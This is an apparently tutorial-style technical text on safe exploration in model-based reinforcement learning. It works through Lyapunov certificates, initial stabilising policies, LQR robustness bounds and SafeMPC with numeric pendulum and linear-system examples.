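A stronger policy can help. Under u = −1.2x the predicted next state is zero, so the predicted fall is the whole of |x|. If the error bar stays the same, the check passes on a very fine grid for |x| between 0.44 and 4.56. But no policy can have a larger predicted fall, so if the error bar is 0.6 + 0.5x², which exceeds |x| everywhere, every policy fails the check at every state. The check then cannot show that any first experiment is safe.

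To take measurements that would reduce the model's uncertainty, an agent with no initial safe policy has to apply actions without knowing that it can recover afterwards. The theoretical algorithm in the 2017 paper builds each set of safe states and actions outward from the previous one, so if the first set is empty, all later ones are too.

### Is the premise circular?

The agent learns a model to find out where a policy is safe, but it can start learning only if someone already knows where the initial policy π₀ is safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) raise a similar objection to earlier methods that rely on safe backup policies, because it is unclear how to find such policies. Their own assumption is easier to satisfy because π₀ only has to work near the target, while some of the earlier methods need a backup policy that works everywhere.

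Some argue that most prior models are accurate near the operating point and get worse farther away. This is plausible for a linear model derived from correct equations of motion, because if the system is smooth, the model's error grows roughly with the square of the distance from that point.

According to the 2016 paper, the reply holds if the prior closed loop is stable at the target and the unknown part g, with π₀ choosing the actions, has zero slope there. Suppose the prior loop is 0.5x and |g| is at most Cx². The next state is then at most 0.5|x| + Cx² from the target, which is less than |x| whenever |x| is below 0.5/C. With C = 0.2, π₀ is safe up to a distance of 2.5, but with C = 20 only up to 0.025. So zero slope guarantees that a safe region exists, but we need a limit on the curvature of g to know the region's size.

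The condition also needs to require that the linear approximation of the prior loop is itself stable, as it is in the pendulum experiment. Without this requirement, the condition allows the continuous-time loop x′ = −x³, which converges to zero, to be combined with the error g = 2x³, which has zero slope there. Together they give x′ = x³, which moves away from zero.

Zero slope is a strict requirement because the linear part of the prior closed loop must be exactly right. The pendulum experiment does not meet it. Berkenkamp and colleagues set the real mass to 0.15 kg and the prior model's to 0.10 kg, and the prior model also omits friction. Both errors change the slope in the upright position.

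The initial policy still stabilises the real pendulum, even though the pendulum is 1.5 times as heavy as the model assumes. The policy is a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which minimises a weighted sum of squared states and actions for a linear model. On the pendulum, it acts like a spring of stiffness k and a damper. Solving the LQR equations in continuous time shows that k is at least twice m̂gl, where m̂ is the mass in the model, whatever weights the engineer chooses. Stabilising the real pendulum, of mass m, requires k to be greater than mgl, so the policy works for any pendulum less than twice as heavy as the model assumes. At the smallest such k, the real pendulum still returns to upright, but it accelerates back at a third of the predicted rate.

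This argument requires a limit on the mass, which an engineer can get from a set of scales, but not an accurate model of the whole system. Learning does have to start from some knowledge of the real machine, as the objection says, but that knowledge can be much less than what the agent later learns.

It still does not determine how large S₀ is. In the same experiment, the safe region computed from the prior model included unsafe states, so an engineer can't take S₀ directly from that model, even when the policy designed with it is sound.

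### The target must be an equilibrium of the real system

All of this relies on the earlier assumption that the real system stays at the target once it gets there. In the 2017 paper, this follows from the premise that π₀ makes the target asymptotically stable, which is possible only if the closed loop stays there. Any later policy must also hold the system at the target. If a neural network outputs a slightly different torque at the upright position, the equilibrium may move.

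A small sensor error can break the assumption. Suppose the angle sensor reads 1 degree too high and the policy acts like a spring with stiffness k = 2mgl. The pendulum then comes to rest where gravity balances the motor, at a true angle of −2 degrees from upright, and the sensor reading stays at −1 degree. The policy may still be safe, but a proof that the reading converges to zero would be false.

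If π₀ is known to keep the state within bounds, an engineer can run it, see where the machine settles and make that state the target. Another common remedy is integral action, in which the controller adds up past errors and uses the sum to adjust its output until the remaining offset is gone. The sum becomes part of the state, so the model and the Lyapunov function have to include it.

The equilibrium assumption also helps bound g. When the target maps to itself in both the prior model and the real system, g is zero there, which is like having one noise-free measurement. If g has Lipschitz constant L_g, then |g(x, u)| is at most L_g(|x| + |u|). Under u = −1.2x, the next state is at most 2.2L_g|x| from the target, so the distance shrinks at every step if L_g is below about 0.45. With the earlier value of 0.3, each step reduces the distance by at least a third, so u = −1.2x is known to be a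 safe initial policy wherever that constant holds, without any measurements.

Error bars from a squared exponential kernel don't reflect this information, because before any data are collected they are as wide at the target as everywhere else. The 2016 paper multiplies a linear term by a Matérn kernel, a common alternative to the squared exponential. The resulting error bars shrink to zero at the target and grow roughly in proportion to the distance from it, so the equilibrium is built into the model.

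### How wrong a linear model can be

For a linear system, we can calculate exactly how much model error a policy tolerates. Suppose that the real system is xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ, with a within ε_a of 1.2 and b within ε_b of 1. Under u = −0.7x, each step multiplies the state by a − 0.7b. The model predicts a factor of 0.5, and in the worst case the errors raise it by ε_a + 0.7ε_b. The policy therefore stabilises every system in this range if

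ε_a + 0.7ε_b < 0.5.

With ε_a = 0.2, for example, the model can be wrong by 40% about the effect of an action.

The tolerable model error depends on the gain. With a gain of 0.3 instead of 0.7, the model predicts a factor of 0.9, which leaves room for an error of only 0.1. With a gain of 1.2, the condition is ε_a + 1.2ε_b < 1, so when ε_a = 0.2 the policy tolerates an error of 66% in b.

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, extend this test to any number of state variables. The dynamics are xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ plus random noise, where A and B are matrices. Their sufficient condition multiplies the error of the closed-loop model by the most that the predicted closed loop can amplify a persistent disturbance. If the product is below 1, a controller that stabilises the model also stabilises the real system. In the example above, a loop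 with factor 0.5 amplifies a constant disturbance by 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so the condition is again 2(ε_a + 0.7ε_b) < 1.

With several state variables, the amplification can be much larger than the speed of convergence suggests. Suppose the predicted closed loop maps (p, q) to (0.5p + 10q, 0.5q). Both state variables eventually halve at every step, as in the example, but a small disturbance to q has a large effect on p. The amplification is about 40, so the condition allows an error of only about 0.025. This limit is close to exact here, because the real system is unstable if it also adds slightly more than 0.025p to the next q.

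### Designing for the error or ignoring it

Dean and colleagues use their condition to design a controller from data. They fit A and B by least squares, bound the error in each, and search for a controller that keeps the product below 1 while minimising an upper bound on the cost. Any controller that meets this constraint stabilises every linear system within the error bounds. If the errors are small enough, the controller's cost exceeds the optimal cost by at most an amount roughly proportional to the error.

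For the one-variable example with equal weights on the squared state and the squared action, the optimal gain is about 0.79. The cost guarantee requires ε_a + 0.79ε_b to be at most about 0.12. The design procedure is guaranteed to find a stabilising controller for sums up to about 0.25, although the optimal gain would stabilise the system for sums up to almost 0.6.

The simpler approach is certainty equivalence, which computes the best controller for the fitted model as if the model were exact. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that once the model error is small enough, the excess cost of this approach is at most proportional to the square of the error. In the example, if the designer believes that a is 1.3 when it is really 1.2, the resulting cost is about 1.5% above the optimum. If the designer believes that a is 1.4, the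 excess is 5.9%, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the excess.

The proof covers only very small model errors. The bound contains the fifteenth power of a number that is about 3 in this example, and that term alone contributes a factor of over ten million. Mania and colleagues say they chose a concise formula over a tight one. They also stress that guaranteeing stability requires a much smaller error for certainty equivalence than for Dean's robust controller. In simulations by Dean and colleagues, controllers that ignored the model error often failed to stabilise the real system, even with abundant data.

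This favours the robust design for π₀. The initial policy must be stable but need not be efficient, and the model is least accurate before learning begins. Certainty equivalence becomes attractive later, when more data have reduced the model's error.

No fixed accuracy is good enough for every system. Mania and colleagues compare a real system with a = 1 and b = ε to a model with a = 1 and b = 0. However small ε is, the action does nothing in the model, so no stabilising controller can be computed from it. Getting the sign of b wrong is more dangerous. If the model has a = 1.2 and b = 0.01 while the real b is −0.01, the computed controller pushes the state the wrong way, although the model's b is off by only 0.02.

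### What carries over to nonlinear systems

Near the target, a smooth nonlinear system behaves almost like a linear one, so if π₀ passes the linear test, it still stabilises some neighbourhood of the target. Here ε_a and ε_b are errors in the slopes of the dynamics at the target.

The size of the region does not carry over. A linear controller that stabilises a linear system does so from every state, but on a nonlinear system it may fail a short distance from the target. Let ρ = ε_a + 0.7ε_b be the slope error in the example, and let curvature add an error of at most Cx². The next state is then at most (0.5 + ρ)|x| + Cx² from the target, so the policy is safe for

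|x| < (0.5 − ρ)/C.

With C = 0.2, raising the slope error from 0.2 to 0.4 shrinks the safe region's limit from 1.5 to 0.5. This formula is one way to obtain S₀ before learning. It requires bounds on the slope error and the curvature near the target, but no error bars for the rest of the state space.

Limits on the motor also shrink the region. If u must stay between −1 and 1, no policy can bring back a state beyond 5 when a = 1.2, because the largest input is smaller than the drift of 0.2x. If the true a is 1.4, the limit is 2.5. A gain of 0.7 still passes the linear test when a is off by 0.2, but with the motor limits that error halves the region.

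The guarantees about data do not carry over to nonlinear systems such as a pendulum either, because they rely on the same A and B applying everywhere in the state space. As Dean and colleagues point out, this property allows linear dynamics to be learned from data collected anywhere in that space.

Their data collection would not be safe on such a machine. They start each trial at zero, apply random actions for a fixed number of steps, and then reset the system. With a = 1.2 and b = 1, ten random actions with a standard deviation of 1 leave the state with a standard deviation of about 9, even without noise. In a linear system these excursions are harmless and even improve the estimate of a, but a pendulum would fall over.

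### Learning without a stabilising policy

Without a supplied π₀, an agent may have to stabilise an unknown linear system in one continuous run. Chen and Hazan (2020) prove in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* that the control cost of doing this is, in the worst case, exponential in the size of the system. They measure size by adding the numbers of state and action variables to other quantities, such as how hard the system is to control.

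For every algorithm, including randomised ones, there is a system on which its total cost exceeds that of the best comparison controller by at least 2^(cL), where L is the system's size and c is a positive constant. The agent cannot reset the system or practise in a simulator, and the bound holds even without noise. Chen and Hazan construct systems whose state grows exponentially before the agent has seen enough to control it. If the state doubles at every step and the agent needs twelve steps to learn how to stop the growth, the state will be about 4,000 times as large by then.

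Chen and Hazan also give an algorithm whose start-up cost is exponential but only slightly worse than the lower bound. It applies large actions to identify A and B, computes a stabilising controller, lets the state shrink, and then optimises performance. Its average cost then approaches that of the best comparison controller. Lale and colleagues independently obtained a similar exponential start-up cost at about the same time, for systems with random noise and quadratic costs.

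The lower bound concerns the worst case, and many systems are easier to stabilise. In 2022 Hu, Wierman and Qu showed that, under additional assumptions, the number of steps needed to stabilise a linear system depends mainly on how many unstable directions it has. This helps with machines that have many state variables but only one or two unstable directions.

If someone can reset the system to zero every few steps, the state has no time to grow, and the agent can learn the dynamics from many short trials. In 2021, Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz used repeated trials to find a stabilising policy by gradually reducing the discounting of future costs. Without any control, the discounted cost of the system xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ is finite if the discount factor γ is below about 0.69. Their algorithm can therefore start with no control and a γ below that threshold, improve the policy for that γ, then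 raise γ and repeat. They prove that this works for linear systems, and near an equilibrium for smooth nonlinear ones. The trials still include unstable policies, so they should be run in a simulator or on a machine that someone can stop safely.

Even a moderate start-up cost is too high for safe learning on a real pendulum, because a pendulum whose motor is too weak stays down once it falls. In a linear system without limits on the action, a controller can return the system to equilibrium from a state of any size once the agent knows A and B. Methods that start without a known π₀ therefore rely on something else to make failure harmless during the first trials.

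### Where initial policies come from

The initial policy is usually a controller designed on a simplified model, as in both papers by Berkenkamp's group. The claimed region is wrong if the slopes are outside the tolerated range, or if S₀ includes states where curvature or the motor's limits dominate the dynamics. It can also be wrong because the model omits something. If the action in the one-variable example takes effect one step late, the gain of 0.7 still stabilises the system, but the gain of 1.2, which tolerated larger errors in a and b, causes growing oscillations. A tolerance for wrong coefficients therefore does not cover a delay, a flexible joint or anything else that adds a state variable.

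Human demonstrations can provide a policy when nobody has a usable model. They show that the demonstrator can recover from the states that occurred, but not that a learned copy can. A skilled demonstrator keeps the machine close to the target, where the correct actions are small and noise can hide how they depend on the state. A copy that learns a gain of 0.15 instead of 0.7 takes similar actions near zero, but the state grows by 5% per step. The region the copy is claimed to stabilise is also wrong if it includes states between or beyond the demonstrated paths that the copy handles badly, or if the demonstrator reacted to something the policy cannot observe.

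If a machine's operating logs show that its existing controller has recovered from 300 randomly chosen disturbances without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the controller fails on fewer than 1% of disturbances of the same kind. This bound does not cover rarer or larger disturbances, and it is misleading if operators stepped in before failures or if the machine has changed since the logs were recorded.

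The same logs may be nearly useless for designing a different controller. If the old controller always applied u = −0.7x, the data determine only the combination a − 0.7b. A system with a = 1.2 and b = 1 produces the same log as one with a = 1.9 and b = 2, but a new gain of 1.5 would stabilise only the first. Random variations in the action, as in the trials by Dean and colleagues, make it possible to estimate a and b separately.

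Even then, a guaranteed error bound can require a lot of data. With one state variable, one action variable and noise a tenth as large as the random actions, the general formula in that paper requires about 6,300 trials to guarantee an error in b of at most 0.1 with 99% confidence. Judging by an ordinary standard error, about ten would be enough. Dean and colleagues therefore also offer a bootstrap, which repeatedly simulates new data from the fitted model, refits the model and measures how much the estimates vary. The resulting error bounds are more realistic but not proven, and they are wrong if the real system is not linear.

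A simulator allows training without risk if its difference from the real system can be bounded. Wendl and colleagues bound the difference between the simulated and real next state at each state and action, and require the initial policy to be safe for every system within that bound. They define safety as a limit on expected cost, so such a policy does not necessarily satisfy the stability premise. Convergence to the target also requires the bound to shrink to zero there.

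The claimed region is wrong if the gap is larger than stated anywhere the policy goes, and it can also be wrong if training covers only a sample of the possible systems. Suppose a is within 0.3 of 1.2 and b is within 0.4 of 1. The gain of 0.7 fails in the worst case, where the state grows by 8% per step. But if we draw a and b uniformly from these ranges, less than 1% of the simulated systems are unstable, and there is a 38% chance that the policy is stable in all of 100 random simulators.

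An engineer who doubts the claim, whatever its source, can choose a smaller S₀, but it may then no longer cover the gap around the target where the grid check fails. With an error bar of 0.4 + 0.2x² and the policy u = −1.2x, the gap extends to 0.44. If the engineer vouches for the policy only up to 0.1, states between 0.1 and 0.44 have no proof of safety. The agent can then take measurements while running π₀ inside the smaller S₀. As the error bar shrinks, the certified range may grow inward until it meets S₀.

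## Collecting data safely and improving the policy

With an initial policy π₀ that stabilises some region S₀, the agent can run the machine there and take measurements. These narrow the model's error bars, so the grid check may certify more states, where the agent can then take measurements too. Berkenkamp's group developed this method in 2016 for a fixed policy, and in 2017 for one that changes as the agent learns.

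### Learning where a fixed policy is safe

In the 2016 paper, an engineer supplies both the policy and the Lyapunov function v, and the experiments serve only to find out where the policy is safe. The algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues repeats three steps:

1. Find the largest c for which every grid point in V(c) passes the decrease condition. The safe set is this V(c) together with S₀.
2. Find the state in the safe set where the model is most uncertain, meaning that σ is largest.
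3. Measure how the system moves from that state under the policy, and update the Gaussian process.

A binary search is enough for the first step, because if V(c) passes, every smaller level set passes too. Berkenkamp and colleagues add that the agent needs less data if it measures only near the edge of the safe set. This makes sense because the set can grow only if states just outside it pass the check.

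Their test used the simulated pendulum from the previous section, which is half a metre long and has a motor too weak to recover it from beyond 30 degrees. After 100 measurements, the certified level set lay inside the truly safe one, unlike the level set computed from the prior model.

The simulation used error bars of two standard deviations instead of the width given by the paper's theorem. With one state variable, 100 measurements, an information capacity of 5 and δ = 0.01, the theorem's formula gives more than 1,000 standard deviations, which would make certification practically impossible. The formula in the 2017 paper gives far fewer.

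The 2016 algorithm cannot find more than the region of attraction of the policy it was given, however long it runs. A different policy might bring the machine back to equilibrium from many more states.

### One round of the 2017 algorithm

The 2017 algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues also chooses the policy. We can follow one round in the one-variable example, where the prior model predicts a next state of 1.2x + u and v = |x|. Suppose we know that the policy π₀, u = −0.7x, stabilises all states with |x| up to 0.4. The error bar for π₀'s actions is 0.1 + 0.2x², as before. For other actions, it widens by 0.3 for each unit of difference from π₀'s action, because the unknown error g has a Lipschitz constant of 0.3. Policies may have a Lipschitz constant of up to 2, which makes L_Δv = 5.5. With τ = 0.01, the grid margin is 0.055.

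The round begins with a search for all pairs of a grid state and an action that satisfy the decrease condition:

Dₙ = {(x, u) : U(x, u) < v(x) − L_Δv τ}

Here U(x, u) is the upper bound on v at the next state for any action u, not just the policy's. At x = 1, the actions from about −1.58 to −0.59 pass, including π₀'s action of −0.7. At x = 3, π₀'s action of −2.1 fails because the predicted next state of 1.5 and the error bar of 1.9 add up to 3.4, but stronger actions, from about −4.05 to −2.75, pass.

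The algorithm then chooses the policy with the largest certified level set:

πₙ, cₙ = the π and c with the largest c such that (x, π(x)) is in Dₙ for every grid point x in V(c)

The policy has to take a passing action at every grid point in the level set, and its actions cannot change faster than L_π allows. In the example, u = −1.2x is the best choice far from the target because it makes the predicted next state zero. It passes for |x| between 0.19 and 4.06. It fails closer to the target, so the new policy follows π₀ up to |x| = 0.4, shifts gradually between 0.4 and 0.65, and applies −1.2x beyond that. Its certified level set reaches about 4.05, compared with 2.1 for π₀. In his thesis, Berkenkamp also sets an upper limit on c to keep forbidden states out of the level set.

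Theorem 3 of the 2017 paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, V(cₙ) lies inside the true region of attraction of πₙ in every round. This guarantee holds even though the algorithm uses the same error bars to select πₙ and to certify it, because the bars are valid for all actions at once.

Next, the algorithm works out which experiments are safe. These are the pairs whose next state stays in the level set even in the worst case:

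Sₙ = {(x, u) : x is in V(cₙ) and U(x, u) ≤ cₙ}

At x = 1, the agent may try any action from about −3.9 to 1.8, a far wider range than the decrease condition allows.

From these pairs, the agent picks the one with the widest interval between the lower and upper bounds on v at the next state. In the example, this pair is at the edge of the level set, at x = 4.05 with an action of about −4.9. The model predicts a next state close to zero but could be wrong by 4. The agent measures the actual next state and updates the model, which narrows the error bars near this pair, then starts the next round.

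### Why an exploratory action may raise v

The policy πₙ has to lower v at every step until the system reaches the target, because the proof of convergence depends on this repeated decrease. An exploratory action happens only once, so it only has to keep the next state in V(cₙ). From there, πₙ can bring the system to the target even if v has risen.

Suppose the agent in the example tries u = 1.5 at x = 1. The model predicts a next state of 2.7 with an error bar of 0.96, so the state will be between 1.74 and 3.66. v is certain to rise, but the experiment is safe because this whole range lies inside the certified level set, which extends to 4.05.

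If exploratory actions also had to lower v, the agent could only move toward the target. After a few steps it would be close to the target and could never go back out to measure anything farther away.

The agent can take several exploratory steps in a row, as long as each action satisfies U(x, u) ≤ cₙ at the state the agent has just measured. This test needs no grid margin because U is a valid bound at every state, not only at grid points. During exploration, the state stays in V(cₙ) but need not converge. The agent switches to πₙ when no exploratory action passes the test or when it has enough data. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore call πₙ a backup policy for exploration.

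A level set is safe only under the policy it was certified for. If a new policy has a smaller certified set, the agent should keep using the old policy until the state enters the new set. The same applies if the agent recomputes v for the new policy, because the new level set may have a different shape and leave out part of the old one. In the theoretical version of the algorithm, the new set always contains the old one, because v is fixed and the certified sets never shrink.

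### What Theorem 4 guarantees

To prove that exploration eventually succeeds, Berkenkamp and colleagues analyse a slower version of the algorithm. It starts from pairs that it already knows to be safe and uses Lipschitz constants to extend this knowledge to their neighbours. A pair at distance d from a known pair (x, u) satisfies the decrease condition if

U(x, u) − v(x) + L_Δv d < −L_Δv τ.

The proof compares this version with an oracle, an idealised learner. Both start from S₀, which here means the states of the initial region paired with π₀'s actions, and neither may leave the safe region. The oracle is given the Lipschitz constants and, for every pair it can safely try, the value of v at the next state to within ε. It always finds the best policy that L_π permits. In each round, it extends this information to neighbouring pairs, finds the largest level set it can certify, and adds pairs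 that are sure to lead back into that set. It stops when nothing changes, and the final set of pairs is R̄_ε(S₀).

Let R_π be the true region of attraction under policy π. Theorem 4 assumes that the noise is limited, that the norm of g is at most B_g, that β follows the formula given earlier, and that the agent always measures the most uncertain pair. The following then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

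(i) V(cₙ) ⊆ R_πₙ

(ii) f(x, u) ∈ R_πₙ for all (x, u) ∈ Sₙ

(iii) R̄_ε(S₀) ⊆ Sₙ ⊆ R̄₀(S₀)

The certified region always lies inside the true region, and no experiment takes the system out of the true region. The agent never accepts an experiment that an oracle with perfect knowledge (ε = 0) would reject. After n* measurements, it has found every experiment that an oracle with accuracy ε would find.

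As printed, the theorem applies all three parts to every n > 0 and never uses n*. A conference referee who reviewed Berkenkamp and colleagues' paper asked what n* was for. The left half of (iii) cannot hold from the first round, and the explanation after the theorem makes clear that it applies only after n* measurements.

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2018) summarise the theorem informally in a later talk, *Safe model-based learning for robot control*. Under suitable conditions, the algorithm can find a nearly maximal set of states on which the policy is stable, without ever leaving the safe set. "Nearly maximal" is relative to the oracle, which uses the same v, grid and Lipschitz constants. If these are poor, the oracle's region can be much smaller than the true region of attraction.

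For example, suppose we use a coarser grid with τ = 0.03 in the one-variable example, so that neighbouring grid points are 0.06 apart. To certify a state just outside the initial region, the algorithm needs a state inside it where v falls by more than 5.5 × (0.06 + 0.03) = 0.495. But v is at most 0.4 in the initial region, so it cannot fall by that much. The oracle has the same problem. Theorem 4 still holds, although the certified region never grows.

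### How many measurements exploration takes

The number n* depends on how fast measurements narrow the intervals for v. The interval for a pair is at most 2L_vβσ wide. Suppose the set of safe experiments has stopped growing and the agent takes N more measurements, always at the most uncertain pair. A standard result for Gaussian processes then gives

(2βσ)² ≤ C q β² γ / N

at the most uncertain pair, where q is the number of state variables, γ is the information capacity, and C = 8/ln(1 + 1/R²) for noise of scale R. Multiplying by L_v² gives a bound on the squared width of the interval. All intervals are therefore narrower than ε once

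N / (β²γ) ≥ C q L_v² / ε².

At this point the agent knows as much as the oracle, so either the set grows or the agent has already caught up. The set can grow at most once for each pair in R̄₀(S₀), which gives

n* / (β²γ) ≥ C q L_v² (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε²,

where |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of pairs on the grid that an oracle with perfect knowledge could safely try.

Theorem 4 as printed has L_v² in the denominator instead. This must be a misprint, because the corollaries in the paper's appendix and the corresponding theorem in the 2016 paper have it in the numerator. (The last corollary also mistakenly omits the square on β.) A change of units confirms the correction. Multiplying v by ten also multiplies L_v and ε by ten, but the problem is the same and should need the same number of measurements. The corrected formula gives the same number, while the printed one divides it by 10,000.

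The bound grows in proportion to the number of grid pairs. A pendulum has two state variables and one action variable, so halving the grid spacing in all three multiplies the number of pairs by about eight. A finer grid allows a larger certified region but weakens the guarantee on exploration.

In the one-variable example, states between −4 and 4 and actions between −5 and 5 form about 200,000 pairs at a grid spacing of 0.02. With R = 0.1, β = 3, γ = 20 and ε = 0.1, the formula requires over six billion measurements, and even this is too low because β and γ increase with n. Without the factor for the number of pairs, the formula would require about 31,000. The proof allows for the worst case, in which the set grows by one pair at a time and the agent has to narrow all its intervals again before each addition. In practice, one measurement gives information about many pairs, and the set can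 grow by thousands of them at once.

For some kernels, there may be no finite n*. Because β² contains γ, the left side of the condition keeps growing only if γ grows more slowly than the square root of n. This is true for the squared exponential kernel, but it can fail for kernels that allow rougher functions, especially with many variables.

### What counts as an improvement

In the theoretical algorithm, every policy has a valid certificate, and neither the certified level set nor the set of safe experiments ever shrinks. The algorithm does not guarantee that the policy gets better at its task, because the step that chooses the policy maximises the size of the level set without regard to the cost.

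Enlarging the region can even raise the cost. In the one-variable example, let the cost of a step be x² + u², and suppose the prior model is exactly right. Starting from x, the total cost is about 2.0x² under u = −0.7x and 2.4x² under u = −1.2x. Changing to u = −1.2x nearly doubles the certified range but raises the total cost by over 20%.

Finding the policy with the largest level set is also intractable in general, so Berkenkamp and colleagues use a different policy update in practice. They train a neural network policy by gradient descent to minimise

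Σ [ r(x, π(x)) + γ J(μ(x, π(x))) + λ (U(x, π(x)) − v(x) + L_Δv τ) ],

where the sum runs over the grid points. Here r is the cost of one step, J is an estimate of the discounted cost from the predicted next state onward, and γ is the discount factor. The last part penalises the policy if v might not fall by enough, and the multiplier λ sets the weight of this penalty. Once the network is trained, the algorithm computes its largest certified level set.

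This update takes cost into account but does not guarantee lower cost in every round. J relies on the model's predictions, which may be wrong, and gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. To guarantee an improvement, we would need bounds on the total cost of both the old and the new policy on the real system, but the certificate only bounds v one step ahead.

The certified region may also shrink. Because the penalty is a sum, a large fall in v at one state can offset a violation at another. If one state passes by 0.3 and another fails by 0.1, the total is −0.2, which appears to satisfy the condition. The certificate is still sound, because the grid check afterwards tests each state separately and ends the level set before the state that fails. If the certified region is too small, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest returning to the previous policy, which is still safe in its own level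 set.

The choice of v limits the tasks the agent can learn. In the experiments, v is the value function for the task's cost, so the states with the lowest cost are also the closest to the target. One referee pointed out that this makes it hard to describe tasks in which the most rewarding states are close to the most dangerous ones. A racing car, for example, is fastest when its tyres are near the limit of their grip.

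The theorem also doesn't cover how well the agent performs while it learns. The same referee noted that the algorithm seems to choose only exploratory actions, and another asked for a regret bound, which limits how much worse the agent performs during learning than the best policy would have. In his thesis, Berkenkamp proves such a bound for an exploration method without safety constraints. Wendl and colleagues have since proved one for safe exploration, but they define safety as a limit on expected cost rather than as stability.

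### The pendulum experiment

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the 2017 algorithm on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor cannot bring it back upright once it tilts past a certain angle. As in the 2016 work, the prior model is linear, with too small a mass and no friction. The initial policy is optimal for this model, but it applies too little torque to the heavier simulated pendulum and has a small region of attraction. The learned policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each.

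After 50 data points, the certified region was larger than at the start and still lay inside the true region of attraction of the new policy. The pendulum never fell during learning. Berkenkamp and colleagues report that control performance improved drastically, and they plot the pendulum's angle over time under the initial and final policies to illustrate this.

This shows that the algorithm can work, but it is limited evidence of how well. The comparison is with a policy designed for the wrong mass, so we don't know whether learning would have beaten a controller designed to tolerate a range of masses. All three referees remarked that the test was simple or limited. The thesis includes extensive hardware experiments on a quadrotor, but they test a different method, which tunes a controller's parameters without learning a dynamics model.

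The experiment also departs from the theory in several ways:

| Departure | Effect on safety | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | The guarantee no longer covers all states at once | Faster, because the error bars are narrower |
| Local Lipschitz constants for v | None, if each is valid for all the states it compares | Much faster |
| Approximate policy update with λ = 1 | None, because the grid check comes afterwards | The policy may have neither the largest region nor the lowest cost |
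| Error bars applied directly to new pairs, without the slower Lipschitz extension | None, if the error bars are valid | Faster, but Theorem 4 no longer guarantees full exploration |
| Exploratory actions only close to those of πₙ | None | Less data needed, because very different actions rarely help to enlarge the region |

Of these, only the fixed β weakens the safety guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that with β = 2 the decrease condition holds with high probability at each state separately, whereas the theorem requires it to hold with high probability at all states jointly. So the theorem does not explain why the pendulum never fell. The 50 safe measurements are not strong evidence on their own either, because even if they had been independent trials, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

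The gap in the proof around the upright position also remains, because nothing in the practical algorithm keeps the network close to π₀ there.

### Reaching the states to be measured

Theorem 4 assumes that the agent can measure any state-action pair in Sₙ, but a real machine has to reach the state first. One referee objected that a reinforcement learning agent cannot sample states and actions at will, because it may have to plan several steps ahead to reach an informative one. Wendl and colleagues make the same criticism more sharply, writing that the method relies on manual resets of the system at each time step. For a pendulum, someone would have to set the angle and angular velocity before every measurement, and it is hard to release a pendulum at an exact speed, though easy to release it from rest.

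Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge the assumption, writing that any safe exploration method is limited in practice by the parts of the state space it cannot reach. The 2016 paper suggests choosing only among states that the agent can reach safely, and the thesis calls the exploration scheme idealised. In the practical algorithm, the agent is supposed to drive the system to the chosen state with πₙ as a backup. But πₙ always drives the system toward the target, so the agent needs other actions to reach states near the edge.

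In the one-variable example, the agent cannot at first reach the most uncertain pair, which is at x = 4.05. From the target, the largest action that is sure to keep the state in the level set is about 3.04, since the error bar for that action is 1.01. If the prior model is exactly right, this action takes the state to 3.04. A second action from there does not help, because the error bar at 3.04 is so wide that the agent can only take actions with a predicted next state below about 2. No sequence of permitted actions takes the state past about 3.06, so the agent cannot reach the outer quarter of the certified range.

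The agent can still measure states up to 3.06. In a Gaussian process, those measurements also narrow the error bars farther out, which may then permit larger actions and let the agent reach the edge. How far the agent can get this way depends on the system and the kernel, and Theorem 4 does not cover it.

The safety guarantees do not depend on resets. The certified region is valid regardless of how the agent obtained its data, and an action that passes U(x, u) ≤ cₙ keeps the system in that region regardless of how it reached x. Without resets, we lose only the guarantee that exploration matches the oracle after n* measurements. The criticism by Wendl and colleagues therefore applies only to the proof that the agent learns everything it safely could. Later methods avoid resets by planning a path to an informative state and back.

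## Planning a return to safety instead of certifying a fixed policy

The 2017 method certifies one policy on a whole level set before the agent relies on it there. Most later methods check individual actions instead. The agent may take an action only if it has a plan that leads back to a known safe set, and the plan has to work for every model consistent with the data. For example, engineers might be able to guarantee a self-driving car's safety only while it moves slowly in the centre of its lane. The car may still speed up or change lanes, as long as it can always return to those conditions.

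This approach checks only states near the current plan, so it does not need a Lyapunov function that fits a large region or a grid over the state space. The agent can also drive to informative states, so it does not need resets. However, it has to solve an optimisation problem while it operates, and it needs predictions several steps ahead, over which model errors compound.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeMPC. In model predictive control, a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action, measures the new state and plans again. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) extended SafeMPC to reinforcement learning tasks.

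The designer specifies which states and actions are allowed, and supplies a backup policy and a safe set. In the 2018 paper, the backup policy must never let the system leave the safe set. The 2019 paper relaxes this requirement. A system that starts in the safe set may leave it for a while under the backup policy, as long as it never reaches a forbidden state. For example, the rectangle of angles and velocities from the 2016 pendulum experiment would qualify if a pendulum that leaves it never reaches a forbidden state.

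SafeMPC guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the system never violates its constraints, however long it runs. Many other predictive controllers limit the probability of a violation at each time step separately. With a limit of 1% per step, the system could violate its constraints ten times in 1,000 steps.

### Predicting a set of states

SafeMPC predicts a set that contains the real state at each future step. It describes this set as an ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q:

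E(p, Q) = {x : (x − p)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (x − p) ≤ 1}

The first set contains only the current state. To predict the next set, the algorithm replaces the prior model h with a linear approximation around the current centre p. A linear map with matrix A turns an ellipsoid with shape matrix Q into another ellipsoid, with shape matrix AQAᵀ. The new centre is h(p, u) + m(p, u), where m is the learned estimate of the model error g.

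The algorithm then bounds the error of this prediction. If l is the largest distance from the centre to any state in the set, each component of the real next state differs from the linear prediction by at most

βσ(p, u) + L_g l + ½ L_∇h l².

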